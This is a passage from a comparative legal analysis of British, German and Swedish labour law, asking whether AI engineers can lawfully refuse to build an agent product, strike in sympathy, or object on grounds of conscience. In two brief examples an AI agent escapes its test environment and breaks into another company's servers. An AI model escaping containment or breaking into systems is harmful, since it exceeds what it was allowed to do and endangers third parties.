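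Read literally, these rules might allow the union to call a refusal over a legal dispute in California, even though members who joined it would break section 41 e. A court would probably try to avoid that odd result, perhaps by holding that section 41 e does not cover disputes under foreign law. The bill's examples are all Swedish statutes, but its definition is not limited to them.

If A's Californian staff are on strike for an agreement, the engineers in Stockholm have a much better case. Otherwise their refusal may count as a protest, and the Labour Court's 2022 ruling on Russian ships suggests that ten days would be too long for a lawful protest.

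German law on this point is less developed. The BAG did not discuss main strikes abroad in its 2007 ruling. A later court would have to choose whether to judge a strike in California by American or German rules, and that could decide the case. If A's staff walked out only because A had dismissed three colleagues, US law might protect them, but under German rules the strike would lack a proper aim. If they were striking for a collective agreement, it would be much easier to support them lawfully from Berlin.

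Distance can also make a sympathy strike obviously unsuited to its purpose. A and B would be about 9,000 kilometres apart, but they compete for the same researchers, who often move between countries. A court that considered this shared labour market as well as the distance might accept that a refusal in Berlin could influence A.

In British law, a trade dispute can concern events abroad only if its outcome is likely to affect the people taking action in Britain in one of the matters listed in section 244, such as discipline or dismissal. If A applied the same rules on outside contacts at its London office, staff there could argue that the Californian dismissals affected their own position.

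They would still need a dispute with their own employer. If a British subsidiary employs them and the American parent dismissed the researchers, a strike against the parent's decision could be secondary action. They would be safer demanding that the subsidiary change its own rules. B's engineers would fail even if the dismissals plainly affected them, because their dispute would not be with their own employer.

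### What a court would have to decide

The BAG could clarify German law by ruling on whether a union may strike to make an employer promise to rehire particular people when a labour court could rule on their dismissals. The appeals now before it concern promises between bargaining parties, so the BAG may address whether a union can strike for such a promise. They do not involve individual dismissals, so the question of whether a union can strike when a labour court could decide the matter will probably have to wait for another case. In a dispute like OpenAI's, a German court would also have to decide which country's law determines whether the main strike is lawful.

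In Sweden, the Labour Court would have to decide whether a demand for reinstatement puts pressure on A "in a legal dispute" when the union does not claim that A broke the law. It would look for the union's main aim in evidence such as the notice of action, the minutes of any negotiations and any pending lawsuit by the researchers. If A were in California, the court would also have to decide whether section 41 e covers a dispute under American law. B could get a first answer quickly, because disputes over industrial action go straight to the Labour Court, which often makes an interim decision soon after a claim is filed. The parties usually comply with that decision, so there is seldom a full judgment.

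A British court would have nothing comparable to decide about B's engineers.

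## Whether refusing a product can be a dispute with one's own employer

The forty engineers in London would have a much better legal position if their dispute were with B. They could still refuse to work on the agent product, but drop the demand that A reinstate the researchers and ask B for something B can grant, such as a right to decline certain projects. Their refusal would then be ordinary industrial action, and a union that held a proper ballot and gave notice would have immunity. Whether a court would accept that the dispute is with B depends on what the engineers ask for and, in Britain, on why they ask for it.

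### Action that also helps somebody else

Under section 224(5) of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, action at the employer in dispute is "primary action". If a union calls primary action in a dispute with B, that action does not count as secondary action in a different dispute, such as the one at A, even if it serves both.

Without this rule, unions could hardly ever co-ordinate strikes. Suppose A's staff and B's staff are both on strike for better protection against dismissal, each against their own employer. The law treats these as separate disputes, so B could otherwise argue that the union had taken secondary action in A's dispute by calling out B's engineers. The union would then lose its immunity, even though the engineers had a valid dispute of their own. Subsection (5) rules out this argument, so the two groups can strike on the same day and openly express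 support for each other.

But the subsection only helps if B's engineers really have a trade dispute with B.

### What a trade dispute can be about

Section 244 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* requires a dispute between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to one or more subjects on a list. The ones most likely to help the engineers are:

- terms and conditions of employment;
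- the allocation of work, or of the duties of employment, between workers or groups of workers;
- discipline and dismissal;
- procedures for negotiating or consulting about any of these, including whether the employer recognises a union.

The list does not include what an employer makes, whom it sells to or whether its products are safe. A union that objects to a product therefore has to turn the objection into a demand about its members' work. A demand by the engineers that B cancel the agent product is about B's business, but a demand that B staff it only with volunteers is about how B allocates work among its engineers, which is on the list.

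The section also protects a union if B gives in to its demand before a dispute has begun. Subsection (4) still treats the demand as made in contemplation of a trade dispute, provided that B's resistance would have led to one, so B cannot concede and later sue over the threat.

### The Cup Final and the disruptive pupil

In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977), union members at the BBC had threatened not to transmit the Cup Final to a satellite over the Indian Ocean, because their union opposed apartheid and the satellite would have made the broadcast available in South Africa. The Court of Appeal found no trade dispute and granted the BBC an injunction.

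The staff lost even though the judges read the definition broadly. Lord Denning thought that "terms and conditions" could include terms that both sides follow in practice but that are not written into the contract. But the union objected only to the broadcast going to South Africa, and had not asked the BBC to change any term, written or unwritten. Denning suggested that the result might have been different if the union had asked for a condition that its members need not take part in broadcasts to South Africa, and the BBC had refused.

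In *P v NASUWT*, a head teacher expelled an unruly boy, known in court as P, but the school's governors reinstated him on appeal. The head then told the staff to teach him. After a ballot, members of the teachers' union NASUWT refused, and temporary teachers taught him separately, according to Thompsons' *P v NASUWT (Court of Appeal, 9 May 2001)*. P sued the union and lost in the High Court, the Court of Appeal and, in February 2003, the House of Lords.

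Thompsons' *P v NASUWT [2003] UKHL 8 (House of Lords)* sets out the argument against the union, which was that a refusal to teach one pupil was not a trade dispute. The Lords thought the dispute was clearly about terms and conditions of employment, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Appeal against teachers’ industrial action dismissed* reports. Barnett (2003), in *House of Lords*, takes the decision as authority for interpreting "trade dispute" widely and in the light of its purpose. The decision also established that a union keeps its immunity despite an accidental and immaterial mistake in the ballot, which would help a union balloting engineers who change teams every few months.

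The teachers won under a stricter definition than the one in force when the BBC staff lost in 1977. At that time, a dispute only had to be "connected with" a subject on the list. In 1982 Parliament changed the test to require that a dispute relate "wholly or mainly" to one of those subjects.

### Which of them an AI product resembles

The engineers' refusal looks very much like the teachers'. Both groups come to work, do everything else the employer asks and refuse one assignment that a manager has expressly given them. The teachers were disputing whether the head could make them teach this boy, so they did not need to ask for a new clause in their contracts.

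But the BBC staff were also refusing an assignment, so this resemblance cannot decide the matter. The most plausible difference is that a disruptive pupil makes the teacher's own day harder and possibly dangerous, while the BBC engineers' day would have been the same whether or not anyone in South Africa was watching. The engineers objected to what happened to the broadcast afterwards.

Most objections to an AI product are of the second kind. Writing code for an agent that might be misused, or that B is releasing too early, feels much like writing any other code. If the forty say only that the product is bad for the world, B will compare them to the BBC staff and will probably win.

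The engineers have a stronger case if the product changes what B requires of them personally. B might expect a safety engineer to sign a safety case she does not believe. Or it might tell engineers to test an agent that could escape and break into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July, and they may reasonably want to know who would be responsible. A dispute over such instructions is about the duties of the job, and *P v NASUWT* suggests that a court would accept it as a trade dispute.

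Otherwise the union can follow Denning's suggestion and ask for a contract term, for example that no engineer has to work on an agent product until outside evaluators have tested it. The demand has to be real. In a 1982 case about a ship that a seafarers' union had blacked, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about terms of employment just by insisting that the employer write the subject into its contracts. A clause on who may decline which work seems to avoid that problem, since it would change what B could ask of its staff. A clause promising every engineer that B would never sell to a particular customer would be much more doubtful.

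### If the engineers are really supporting A's staff

In the test case, the forty have already announced that they want A to take back three researchers. If their union now demands a contract clause from B, B will call the clause a pretext.

British courts will look into why there is a dispute, as well as what set it off. In 1983 the Court of Appeal heard a case about a telephone engineers' union whose members had refused to connect Mercury, a new private network, to British Telecom's. The union said that its members feared redundancies. According to Brightmine's *Mercury Communications Ltd v (1) Scott-Garner (2) the Post Office Engineering Union* (1983), the judges went through the union's documents and letters and concluded that it probably could not show this. The dispute seemed to arise from the union's political objections to the government's policies.

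This approach can also help a union. Ten years later, teachers boycotted the new national curriculum tests, and the London borough of Wandsworth argued that the teachers were really attacking education policy. The Court of Appeal found that the dispute was mainly about workload, and the boycott went ahead. Many of the teachers surely disliked the policy too, but a dispute can be mainly about workload and still have a second motive.

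B's engineers could say that the dismissals at A only prompted their dispute with B. They would say that they had assumed a safety researcher could talk to outside evaluators without losing her job, that the dismissals made them doubt this, and that they now want B to put the protection in writing. That would be a credible dispute with B about discipline and dismissal.

A judge could test whether the dispute is mainly with B by asking when the engineers would go back to work on the product. It is if they would return as soon as B signed an agreement, even though A had not moved, but not if they would return as soon as A reinstated the researchers, even though B had refused all their demands. The judge could probably tell which is true from the union's emails, the ballot paper and forty people's social media posts. A union that wants to rely on section 224(5) should therefore decide what it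 is demanding from B before it calls any industrial action, and accept that B can end the action by meeting those demands without doing anything for the three researchers.

B would probably ask for an interim injunction, as Mercury did. The union has a better chance of resisting one here than it would with plain sympathy action, because it can at least argue that there is a trade dispute.

### The campaign at Google DeepMind

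Staff at Google DeepMind in London are already making such demands of their own employer. The campaign began after Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge in February 2025 not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. It grew in the spring of 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks.

On 5 May, Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. The staff asked management in a letter to recognise that union and Unite, and gave it ten working days to agree or accept mediated talks. Google pointed out that only union members had voted.

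The workers want:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries;
- the old pledge on weapons and surveillance back;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

The plans for "research strikes" are part of the same campaign.

On 20 May the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas, the public conciliation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body that can make an employer recognise a union. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a *WIRED* report, the unions asked the committee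 to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. A union official complained that management had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to staff who wanted a union and to those who did not.

As of early December there was no public date for the ballot, though the organisers expected it within months. Steinhorn reports that about 1,200 people would be covered (earlier accounts said roughly 1,000) and that the unions will win if more people vote yes than no. The organisers hope more than half will vote, and they would like staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain to copy them.

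If the unions called a research strike, its legality would depend on which demand was the main one. A strike for the right to refuse projects would probably concern terms and conditions, since that demand is close to what Denning had in mind in 1977. The demand to end military contracts is close to what the BBC staff wanted. Google's lawyers would certainly quote the campaign's explanations of why it exists, and Steinhorn says much of the impetus came from anger about the Israeli military's use of the company's technology in Gaza. The unions would be wise to ballot only on the right to refuse.

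### Pay, hours and holidays

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management argues that staff can negotiate over pay, hours and holidays but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. The organisers want a collective agreement that covers both. They asked for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed" in an email to colleagues on the day of the application.

The company has a good argument that the committee could not make it bargain over work for the Pentagon. When the committee compels recognition, the employer must by default bargain only over "pay, hours and holidays", as the Court of Appeal explained in *BALPA v Jet2*. Those words can be read somewhat broadly, and the airline pilots who brought that case persuaded the court that "hours" could cover proposals about their rosters. But it is hard to see how the words could extend to Pentagon work.

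But this is a default for compulsory bargaining. When an employer recognises a union voluntarily, the 1992 Act uses a wider definition of collective bargaining, which includes terms and conditions of employment in general. Google is free to bargain over a right to refuse projects. Even on pay, compulsory recognition requires the employer to negotiate but not to agree.

What a union may strike for is a separate matter that depends on section 244, whose list is much longer than pay, hours and holidays. A union does not need recognition before it ballots its members, and it can call a strike to obtain recognition. The table gives the likely position for some possible demands at DeepMind.

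| Demand | Would compulsory recognition make Google bargain over it? | Could a union lawfully strike for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Yes | Yes |
| A right to refuse projects on moral grounds | No | Probably |
| An independent ethics body | No | Doubtful, unless it deals mainly with what staff have to do |
| An end to military contracts | No | Probably not |

So management is probably right that winning the ballot would not oblige it to discuss military work, but staff may still press for a right to refuse such work.

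An agreed right to refuse could also help engineers who want to support staff elsewhere. Engineers who used it properly would be keeping to their contracts, so B might have no claim against them. Much would depend on the wording, since an engineer who thinks the agent product is dangerous could rely on such a clause more easily than one who has no objection to the product and only wants to put pressure on A.

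### What a German agreement can regulate

A strike in Germany must aim at a collective agreement, so a union at B would have to show that such an agreement could cover its demand.

The Bundesarbeitsgericht (BAG) dealt with a similar problem in its *Urteil vom 24.4.2007, 1 AZR 252/06* (2007), on strikes over a restructuring. The printing press maker Heidelberger Druckmaschinen had decided to move assembly work from Kiel to the United States and another German plant, which would have eliminated 562 of about 1,050 jobs in Kiel. The metalworkers' union IG Metall asked for a basic notice period of three months plus two months for every year of service, up to 24 months of retraining on full pay, and severance of two months' pay per year of service. It did not formally demand that the company drop the plan. Its strikes in March and April 2003 stopped production.

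The employers' association estimated that these demands would cost around €200 million and argued that the union's real aim was to make the move impossible. The court refused to consider whether the union had an unstated aim and judged the strike by the union's formal decision, as in the printers' case two months later. Even if the demands together made the move pointless, that did not make the strike unlawful. Only a demand aimed at destroying the employer economically would be unlawful. The judges did not decide whether the union could have demanded that the company abandon its plan.

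A German court would therefore be much less concerned than a British one with whether B's engineers had an unstated motive relating to A. If their union formally demanded a right to decline agent projects, the court would normally judge the strike by that demand. Such a right concerns the content of the employment relationship, which is what collective agreements regulate. The union might also demand long notice before B assigns anyone to the product and generous pay for those who accept, which could make the product expensive to build without prohibiting it.

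A demand to cancel the product would raise the question that the judges left open in 2007. B would argue that its constitutional freedom to run a business includes choosing its products. In reply, the union could cite Landesarbeitsgericht Nürnberg's *7 SLa 213/24* (2025), the ruling on joint applications to extend a collective agreement. That court read "working and economic conditions" broadly, to cover every factor that helps to shape the conditions of employment. It described the core of business freedom as decisions such as closing a plant or substantially cutting it back, and added that collective agreements can delay even those.

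This does not settle whether a union can decide which products B makes. What a company makes seems at least as central to its business as how many plants it has. But a right for individual engineers to decline would interfere much less, because B could still build the agent with everyone else. In Germany, a single unlawful demand can make a whole strike unlawful, so a cautious union would ask for the right to decline without asking B to cancel the product.

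The Nuremberg ruling also shows how much a union gains by making its own demand. The employer, a wholesaler, had counted almost 700 strike days across four warehouses by January 2024 and expected to lose more than €13 million. It argued that the strike was really a kind of sympathy strike, because the extension would benefit workers at other companies, and that the wholesaler had no close economic ties with those companies. The court saw the similarity but held that the union was pursuing its own aim, so the employer's ties to the other companies did not matter. If the BAG agrees on appeal, a union striking for its own demand at B should not have to show any economic link between A and B.

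### Who directs the work in Sweden

In Sweden the employer decides what the business produces and who does which work, unless a statute or an agreement limits this right. The unions accepted this principle in a 1906 compromise, in return for the employers' recognition of the right to organise, and Swedish courts still apply it. An employee normally has to do any work naturally connected with the employer's business and within her general professional skills. Building an agent product easily meets both conditions for a software engineer at an AI developer.

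But a union may bargain over the principle itself, just as A's staff could bargain over monitorability. It could ask B for a right to refuse projects, or even for a say in which products B develops, though a British union could not safely strike for such a say. Any agreement B has already signed would limit the union's right to strike in the same way as at A.

Under section 34 of the Co-Determination Act, if a union with a collective agreement disagrees with the employer about whether a member's contract obliges her to do certain work, the union's view prevails until the dispute is resolved. The employer can override this only if there are exceptional reasons why the work cannot wait, and a union that uses the power without good grounds may have to pay damages. The power would be of little use to the forty engineers under ordinary contracts, since building AI products is clearly their job.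 But if the agreement already limited the projects that B could assign, it would be very useful, because the engineers could stay off the product while the two sides argued about what the limit meant.

The Labour Court tolerates mixed aims, so it would probably not object if engineers with a serious demand on B also hoped to help the researchers at A. A Swedish union has less reason to disguise sympathy action, because it can openly give notice of it when there is lawful action at A. A demand on B is most useful when there is no such action, because it lets the engineers act without a strike at A.

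## Whether engineers are protected without a union's call

Few AI researchers have a union at work, so a refusal to build B's agent product would probably begin in a group chat, where employees discuss the news from A and agree to stop working on the product. That agreement does not make the refusal a lawful strike in any of the three countries.

| | Who must call the action | Vote | Notice to the employer |
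|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A trade union | A ballot with at least 50% turnout and a majority in favour | Seven days before the ballot opens, then ten days before the action |
| Germany | A trade union, to obtain or support a collective agreement | No legal requirement | No fixed period |
| Sweden | A trade union, under its own rules | No legal requirement | Seven working days |

### The British timetable

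The British steps are only worth taking if the dispute is with B, because no ballot can make secondary action lawful. Suppose the forty join a union and demand a contract clause letting them decline certain projects. The union must write to B at least seven days before the first voting paper goes out, saying how many people it will ballot, what kind of jobs they do and where they work. It need not name them. B must also receive a sample voting paper at least three days before the ballot opens.

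The union then ballots every member it expects to call on, and nobody else. If all forty are members, at least twenty must vote, so eleven votes in favour could be enough. The 2025 Act will abolish this turnout rule but has not done so yet. With fifty or fewer voters, the union doesn't need an independent scrutineer. The union must tell B the result before the ten days' notice of action can start. Even if voting takes a week, more than three weeks pass before anyone can lawfully refuse work.

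The union cannot back the refusal first and ballot afterwards, because a ballot does not count if the union has already called or endorsed the action. According to the Local Government Association, lay officers and even members of an improvised strike committee can endorse action on the union's behalf, so a workplace representative who posts "we're all out on Monday" in a group chat may have committed the union to the action. For the union to escape liability, its leaders must disown the call in writing to the representative, to B and, as far as possible, to the members taking part, and a "conditional and half-hearted reprimand" is not enough.

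### Unofficial action in Britain

If the forty go ahead on Monday anyway, their right to claim unfair dismissal depends on whether any of them belongs to a union.

Under section 237 of the 1992 Act, anyone whom B dismisses while she is taking part in unofficial action loses that right. B could pick out the three engineers its managers like least, and a tribunal could not consider whether that was fair. One union member among the forty makes the action unofficial for everybody, unless that member's union has backed it. (Membership that has nothing to do with the job does not count.)

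If none of the forty is a union member, the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* does not treat their action as unofficial. Section 238 then applies, as it does to official action, so a tribunal can judge the dismissals unless B treats everyone alike. If one engineer joined a union last month for protection, the other 39 could lose this access to a tribunal.

The Local Government Association tells councils that the immunity covers only official action and that organisers of unofficial action are personally liable for damages. The Act's wording is more favourable to organisers, since the ballot and notice rules apply to acts "done by a trade union". An engineer who acts for no union and organises a stoppage over her own terms at B can argue that she has immunity without a ballot. If none of the participants is a union member, they might also claim the same protection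 against dismissal as official strikers, though the heading of the relevant section mentions only official action and a tribunal might hesitate. Neither argument works in the test case, because the refusal is secondary action. The organiser would also lack the limit on damages, which applies to unions, and there is more to gain from suing an AI engineer with valuable shares than from suing most strikers.

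Under section 223, the organisers of a strike have no immunity if one of the reasons for it is that an employer dismissed staff for taking part in unofficial action. If B dismissed five of the forty for unofficial action, a union that called a strike to get them back would have no immunity, even after a fully valid ballot of all B's staff. The section refers to dismissals by "an employer", so it would also cover dismissals by A. If A had dismissed the three researchers for taking part in an unofficial walkout, A's own staff could not lawfully strike for them. In the test case the three were not on strike, so section 223 does not apply.

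### The Gorillas couriers

German courts have recently dealt with a strike that began much as one at an AI developer might. In October 2021 couriers at the grocery delivery company Gorillas stopped work in Berlin. They called themselves the Gorillas Workers Collective and organised mainly through social media and short messages. The weekly paper Jungle World reports that their complaints included poor safety and late pay, and cites a union estimate that the company dismissed about 350 people in Berlin and Leipzig.

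ADVANT Beiten's *Participation in a “wildcat strike” can justify extraordinary dismissal* (2022) describes three couriers who were dismissed after they took part in a four-day strike and ignored repeated requests to return to work. Bor's *Spontan ist verboten* (2022) reports that the Berlin Labour Court rejected all three couriers' challenges on 6 April 2022, holding that a strike is lawful only if a union backs it. The court accepted dismissal without notice for two of them. The third courier's part in the strike was less clear, but the court upheld that dismissal because it came in the first months of the job, when German employees have little protection.

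A month earlier, on 7 March 2022, another chamber of the same court had rejected a Gorillas dismissal, saying it was by no means settled law that a call for a wildcat strike breaches the employee's duties, as LabourNet (2023) reports. But the regional labour court upheld the three dismissals on 25 April 2023, and the BAG then refused to let the couriers appeal.

In *HR Lawyers prevents extension of labour disputes by way of "wildcat" strikes* (2024), the company's lawyers, KLIEMT.HR Lawyers, wrote that the BAG had fully followed their reasoning. That probably overstates the result. The BAG rejected two applications for permission to appeal as unfounded and one as inadmissible, so it did not hear the appeals or rule on the couriers' main argument, that the European Social Charter also protects strikes by loose groups. The old rule stands, but the BAG has not re-examined it in a full judgment.

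The lower courts left a little room for strikes without a union. According to the lawyers, the strikers must at least form a group with some membership structure and vote on their demands. Forty engineers could do that in a week. But they would also need a demand that a collective agreement can regulate, and the reinstatement of three people at another company is not one.

If B's engineers refuse work without a union's call, they still owe B their labour. *Rechtsfolgen rechtswidriger Streiks* (2022), a paper by the German parliament's research service, sets out the consequences of unlawful strikes. B could dismiss the engineers, but a court would weigh how large a part each one played, whether she could tell that the action was unlawful, and whether B had provoked it by its own wrongdoing. B would normally have to give a warning before an ordinary dismissal for misconduct. The engineers'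 behaviour would help them, because the forty would be at their desks offering to do other work, whereas some of the Gorillas protesters blocked warehouses and turned delivery bikes upside down.

Damages are the more alarming risk. In 1958 the BAG held that people who jointly and unlawfully stop work are each liable for the employer's whole loss, so B could in theory demand the full cost of a delayed launch from one engineer. Some scholars think each engineer should owe only the share of the loss she caused. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly believed the strike was lawful owes nothing, but such a belief is hard to claim when no union has called the strike.

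### The refuse collectors in Stockholm

In Sweden, the Labour Court has heard a case about workers who acted without their union. RenoNorden, a refuse company, told its collectors to help with an inventory of the keys to its customers' bin rooms. On 5 July 2017, the third day of the inventory, about fifty of them did no work. Their union later told the court that they had refused only the inventory and had been willing to do their normal rounds, but that managers had then locked the keys away. B's engineers would make a similar argument.

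In *Dom nr 14/18* (2018), Arbetsdomstolen did not believe this and found that the collectors had jointly decided to collect no rubbish until the company dropped the inventory. The union had not made that decision, so the strike was unlawful. The collectors honestly thought that the inventory was outside their contracts and that the union agreed, but this did not entitle them to stop their other work to put pressure on the company. Section 34 of the Co-Determination Act gives a union's reading of the contract priority for a time, but the collectors could not rely on it to refuse the inventory because the union had not invoked it.

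The employers' association sued on 7 July, and a week later the court ordered those it could reach to go back to work, except people with a doctor's certificate. An order issued that quickly would cut the engineers' ten days short.

The starting point for damages is 2,000 kronor at 1992 prices for each participant in an unlawful strike, and the association asked for 5,000 from each. According to L&E Global's *Sweden*, the collectors had to pay more than the customary amount. Lawmakers wanted the sum to be a real sacrifice for people on ordinary wages without ruining them, so it would hardly deter an AI engineer. But the court can go considerably higher if a strike lasts long, does serious financial damage or continues in defiance of its order. RenoNorden also warned the collectors that they could lose their jobs if they stayed out.

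That case concerned a company with a collective agreement. If B has none, the engineers have no agreement to break. But the constitutional right to take action still belongs to unions, and B could treat each engineer as someone who simply refuses to do her job.

A union in Sweden can be very small, however. In 2014 a syndicalist group of Stockholm bus drivers blockaded buses that carried adverts for the Sweden Democrats, a party it considered racist. The group had no collective agreement and let its members decide on any action. Arbetsdomstolen's *Dom nr 13/16* (2016) describes it as an employees' organisation. The employers sued the group for giving too little notice and being vague about the blockade's scope. Five members refused to drive these buses on ten occasions and drove the others as usual. When the first driver refused, the company had not yet received the notice and took his conduct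 for an individual's refusal to work.

B's Stockholm engineers could probably set up a similar organisation, adopt rules, vote and send B a notice. They would need a few evenings and seven working days. Their sympathy action would still be lawful only if it supported lawful action at A.

### The doctors who refused to develop a drug

Without a union's call, an engineer can rely only on whatever individual right she has to refuse the work. German law is the most generous of the three. On 24 May 1989 the BAG ruled on the dismissal of research doctors who had refused to work on a drug against nausea and vomiting (2 AZR 285/88). The doctors had learned that the drug might also relieve radiation sickness, and feared that armies would use it to keep soldiers fighting in a nuclear war. In *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*, Kort (1990) treats the case as one about conscience and protection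 against dismissal.

The BAG defined a decision of conscience as a serious moral decision, about good and evil, that a person feels bound to follow and could not go against without real distress. The doctors had to explain how the particular task brought them into this conflict. If they could, the judges were not entitled to decide whether their moral view was correct or important enough.

An employer in Germany must use its right to give instructions fairly, and the BAG held that this rules out assigning work that causes an avoidable conflict of conscience. To decide what is fair, a court looks at:

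- whether the employee should have expected such work when she took the job;
- whether the employer urgently needs this particular person to do it;
- whether the same conflict is likely to come up again and again.

The BAG set aside the judgment against the doctors and sent the case back to the lower court, so they did not win outright. It also said that an employer may dismiss someone whose conscience prevents her from doing the job if there is no other work for her. The BAG took a similar position on 24 February 2011 in the case covered in *Kündigung wegen Arbeitsverweigerung aus Glaubensgründen* (2011), where a Muslim shop worker had refused to stock shelves with alcohol.

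An engineer in Berlin who sincerely believes that B's agent will help people to commit terrible crimes could rely on this ruling. B has 400 engineers, and if it has other products it can find her other work. Her position is weaker if B hired her to build agents and makes nothing else. Reassignment also becomes harder as more engineers refuse, so the right may fail if forty of them invoke it rather than two.

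### Conscience in Britain and Sweden

British law gives no general right to refuse work on grounds of conscience. Parliament has created a few specific rights, most notably for abortion, and the courts read them narrowly. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against two Glasgow midwives who objected to supervising staff involved in abortions, because the right to refuse covers only hands-on participation. Most software engineers would be further removed from what they object to than the midwives were.

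The Equality Act 2010 offers more, since it protects both religious and philosophical beliefs. In 2009 an appeal tribunal accepted that a belief in a moral duty to act on climate change could qualify. A deeply held conviction about the dangers of advanced AI might too, if it is more than an opinion on the current evidence. But having a protected belief does not automatically entitle an employee to refuse work that conflicts with it. A London registrar who refused for religious reasons to conduct civil partnerships lost her case in Britain and, in 2013, at the European Court of Human Rights. An employer can defend a rule that disadvantages people with a certain belief by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. B would find that harder to show if it could easily give the engineer other work.

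Swedish law protects her less, because its discrimination statute covers religion and "other belief", which courts and officials understand as something comparable to religion. A secular objection to a technology would probably fall outside it. Even religious objectors have lost in court. In 2017 the Labour Court rejected the claim of a midwife whom clinics would not employ because she refused to take part in abortions, and the European Court of Human Rights declined to take up her complaint in 2020.

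### An objection to how A treated its staff

These rights all depend on an objection to the work itself, and the forty engineers have not stated one. If an engineer was content to build the agent in September, refuses for ten days in October, and would start again once A took three people back, her objection is to A's conduct and not to building the agent. She may feel it as strongly as the doctors felt theirs, but it concerns dismissals that B has not asked her to carry out.

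An engineer could argue that safety researchers help find out whether such products are dangerous, and that her conscience forbids her to build powerful agents in an industry that dismisses them for talking to outsiders. German judges do not assess whether a moral view is reasonable, so they could not dismiss this argument as far-fetched. They could still ask why building the agent would become acceptable as soon as A reinstated the three researchers, when nothing about the agent had changed. She would have a good answer if B had relied on the researchers' work to check its own product. In the test case, a court would probably conclude that the engineers are using the refusal to put pressure on A.

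The ten-day limit and the joint announcement also count against a claim of conscience, although they make the refusal look moderate as industrial action. Some of the forty may also have a real objection to the product. Those who do should tell B individually, in their own words, and be prepared to keep refusing after the dispute at A ends.

### Serious and imminent danger

Workers in all three countries may leave a dangerous workplace without waiting for a union. A 1989 EU directive protects those who leave because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, and Britain has kept similar rules in the Employment Rights Act 1996. This protection would rarely help engineers who refuse to build an AI product, because an agent being developed in an office rarely endangers the people building it.

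The Stockholm bus dispute shows how strictly the authorities may apply such rules. Before the syndicalists' blockade, safety representatives from a larger union had ordered work with the buses to stop because they feared the adverts would provoke threats and violence against drivers. Sweden's Work Environment Authority lifted the order on 22 August 2014 because it saw no immediate and serious danger to life or health. The syndicalists also reminded drivers of the Work Environment Act's rule for individuals, under which a worker who finds such a danger must promptly tell the employer or a safety representative, and owes no damages for not working until told whether to continue.

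British law goes a little further, because it also protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect "other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In 1999 an appeal tribunal accepted that this includes the public, in the case of a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. His case is the best British precedent for an engineer who refuses to release something dangerous. She could compare herself to the chef if B told her to switch on an agent that had just escaped its test environment, but hardly if the release were six months away and others still had to test the product, because the danger would not be imminent.

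Section 237 generally bars unofficial strikers from claiming unfair dismissal, but an engineer keeps the right to claim if the main reason for her dismissal was that she acted on such a danger or made a protected disclosure.

### Reporting wrongdoing

"Protected disclosure" is the British term for whistleblowing that the law covers. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. She can normally tell her employer or the appropriate regulator, but the conditions for telling the press are stricter. Dismissal for a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, regardless of length of service, and compensation is not capped.

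In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in Berlin or Stockholm who reasonably believes that her employer is hiding a serious risk that the Act requires it to report can use the employer's internal channel or go straight to the authorities. She may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. If her employer then punishes her, it has to prove that it had another reason.

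Neither law binds Britain, but an engineer in London may still be protected if she reports a breach of the AI Act, because the 1996 Act covers breaches of legal obligations under any country's law. She would be safest telling B first, as the European Commission is not one of the regulators that British law lists.

None of this gives an engineer a right to stop building the product. In 2006 the Court of Appeal ruled on the case of a teacher who had broken into his school's computer system to prove that it was insecure, and then told the head. It held that the law protected what he told the head, but that the school could discipline him for breaking in. B could likewise say that it dismissed the engineer for refusing to do her work, not for her report. A tribunal would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

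However, no employment contract in Germany or Sweden can oblige an engineer to build a system for the EU market that the AI Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Nothing in the test case suggests that B's agent is illegal. B's engineers also have no inside information about A, so if anyone has a whistleblowing claim over the dismissals, it is the three researchers.

### Resigning instead

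Some AI researchers have avoided these difficulties by leaving. Sofia Liguori, who worked on routing power more efficiently through the electricity grid, left DeepMind over its military contracts. The day after Google announced its Pentagon contract in April 2026, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday for a personal "sick-out". She resigned in October and urged her colleagues in a letter to "stay human" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Others in the industry have quit because they fear that AI could turn against humanity. The union campaign by Liguori's colleagues seeks a right to refuse projects such as the Pentagon contract and keep their jobs.

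Many employees reporting sick on the same morning might count as a strike, although one person taking leave does not. More than thirty of the Stockholm refuse collectors reported sick within a few days of stopping work. The Labour Court treated this as part of their unlawful strike, while accepting that some may really have been ill.

More than thirty also resigned, many of them handing in their letters together. The court did not count the resignations as part of the strike, because nothing showed that the collectors would have stayed if the company had dropped the inventory. B's engineers could likewise resign together if they gave proper notice and intended to leave. Resignations that lapsed as soon as A took the three researchers back would look much more like industrial action.

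## The proportionality test applied to the refusal

Suppose A and B are both in Germany, and a German union has called a hundred of A's staff out on a three-week strike for a collective agreement on outside contacts and dismissals. Nobody disputes that the strike is lawful. The same union has called on B's forty engineers to support the strike by refusing to work on the agent product for ten working days. If the refusal meets every other legal requirement, B can object only that it is disproportionate.

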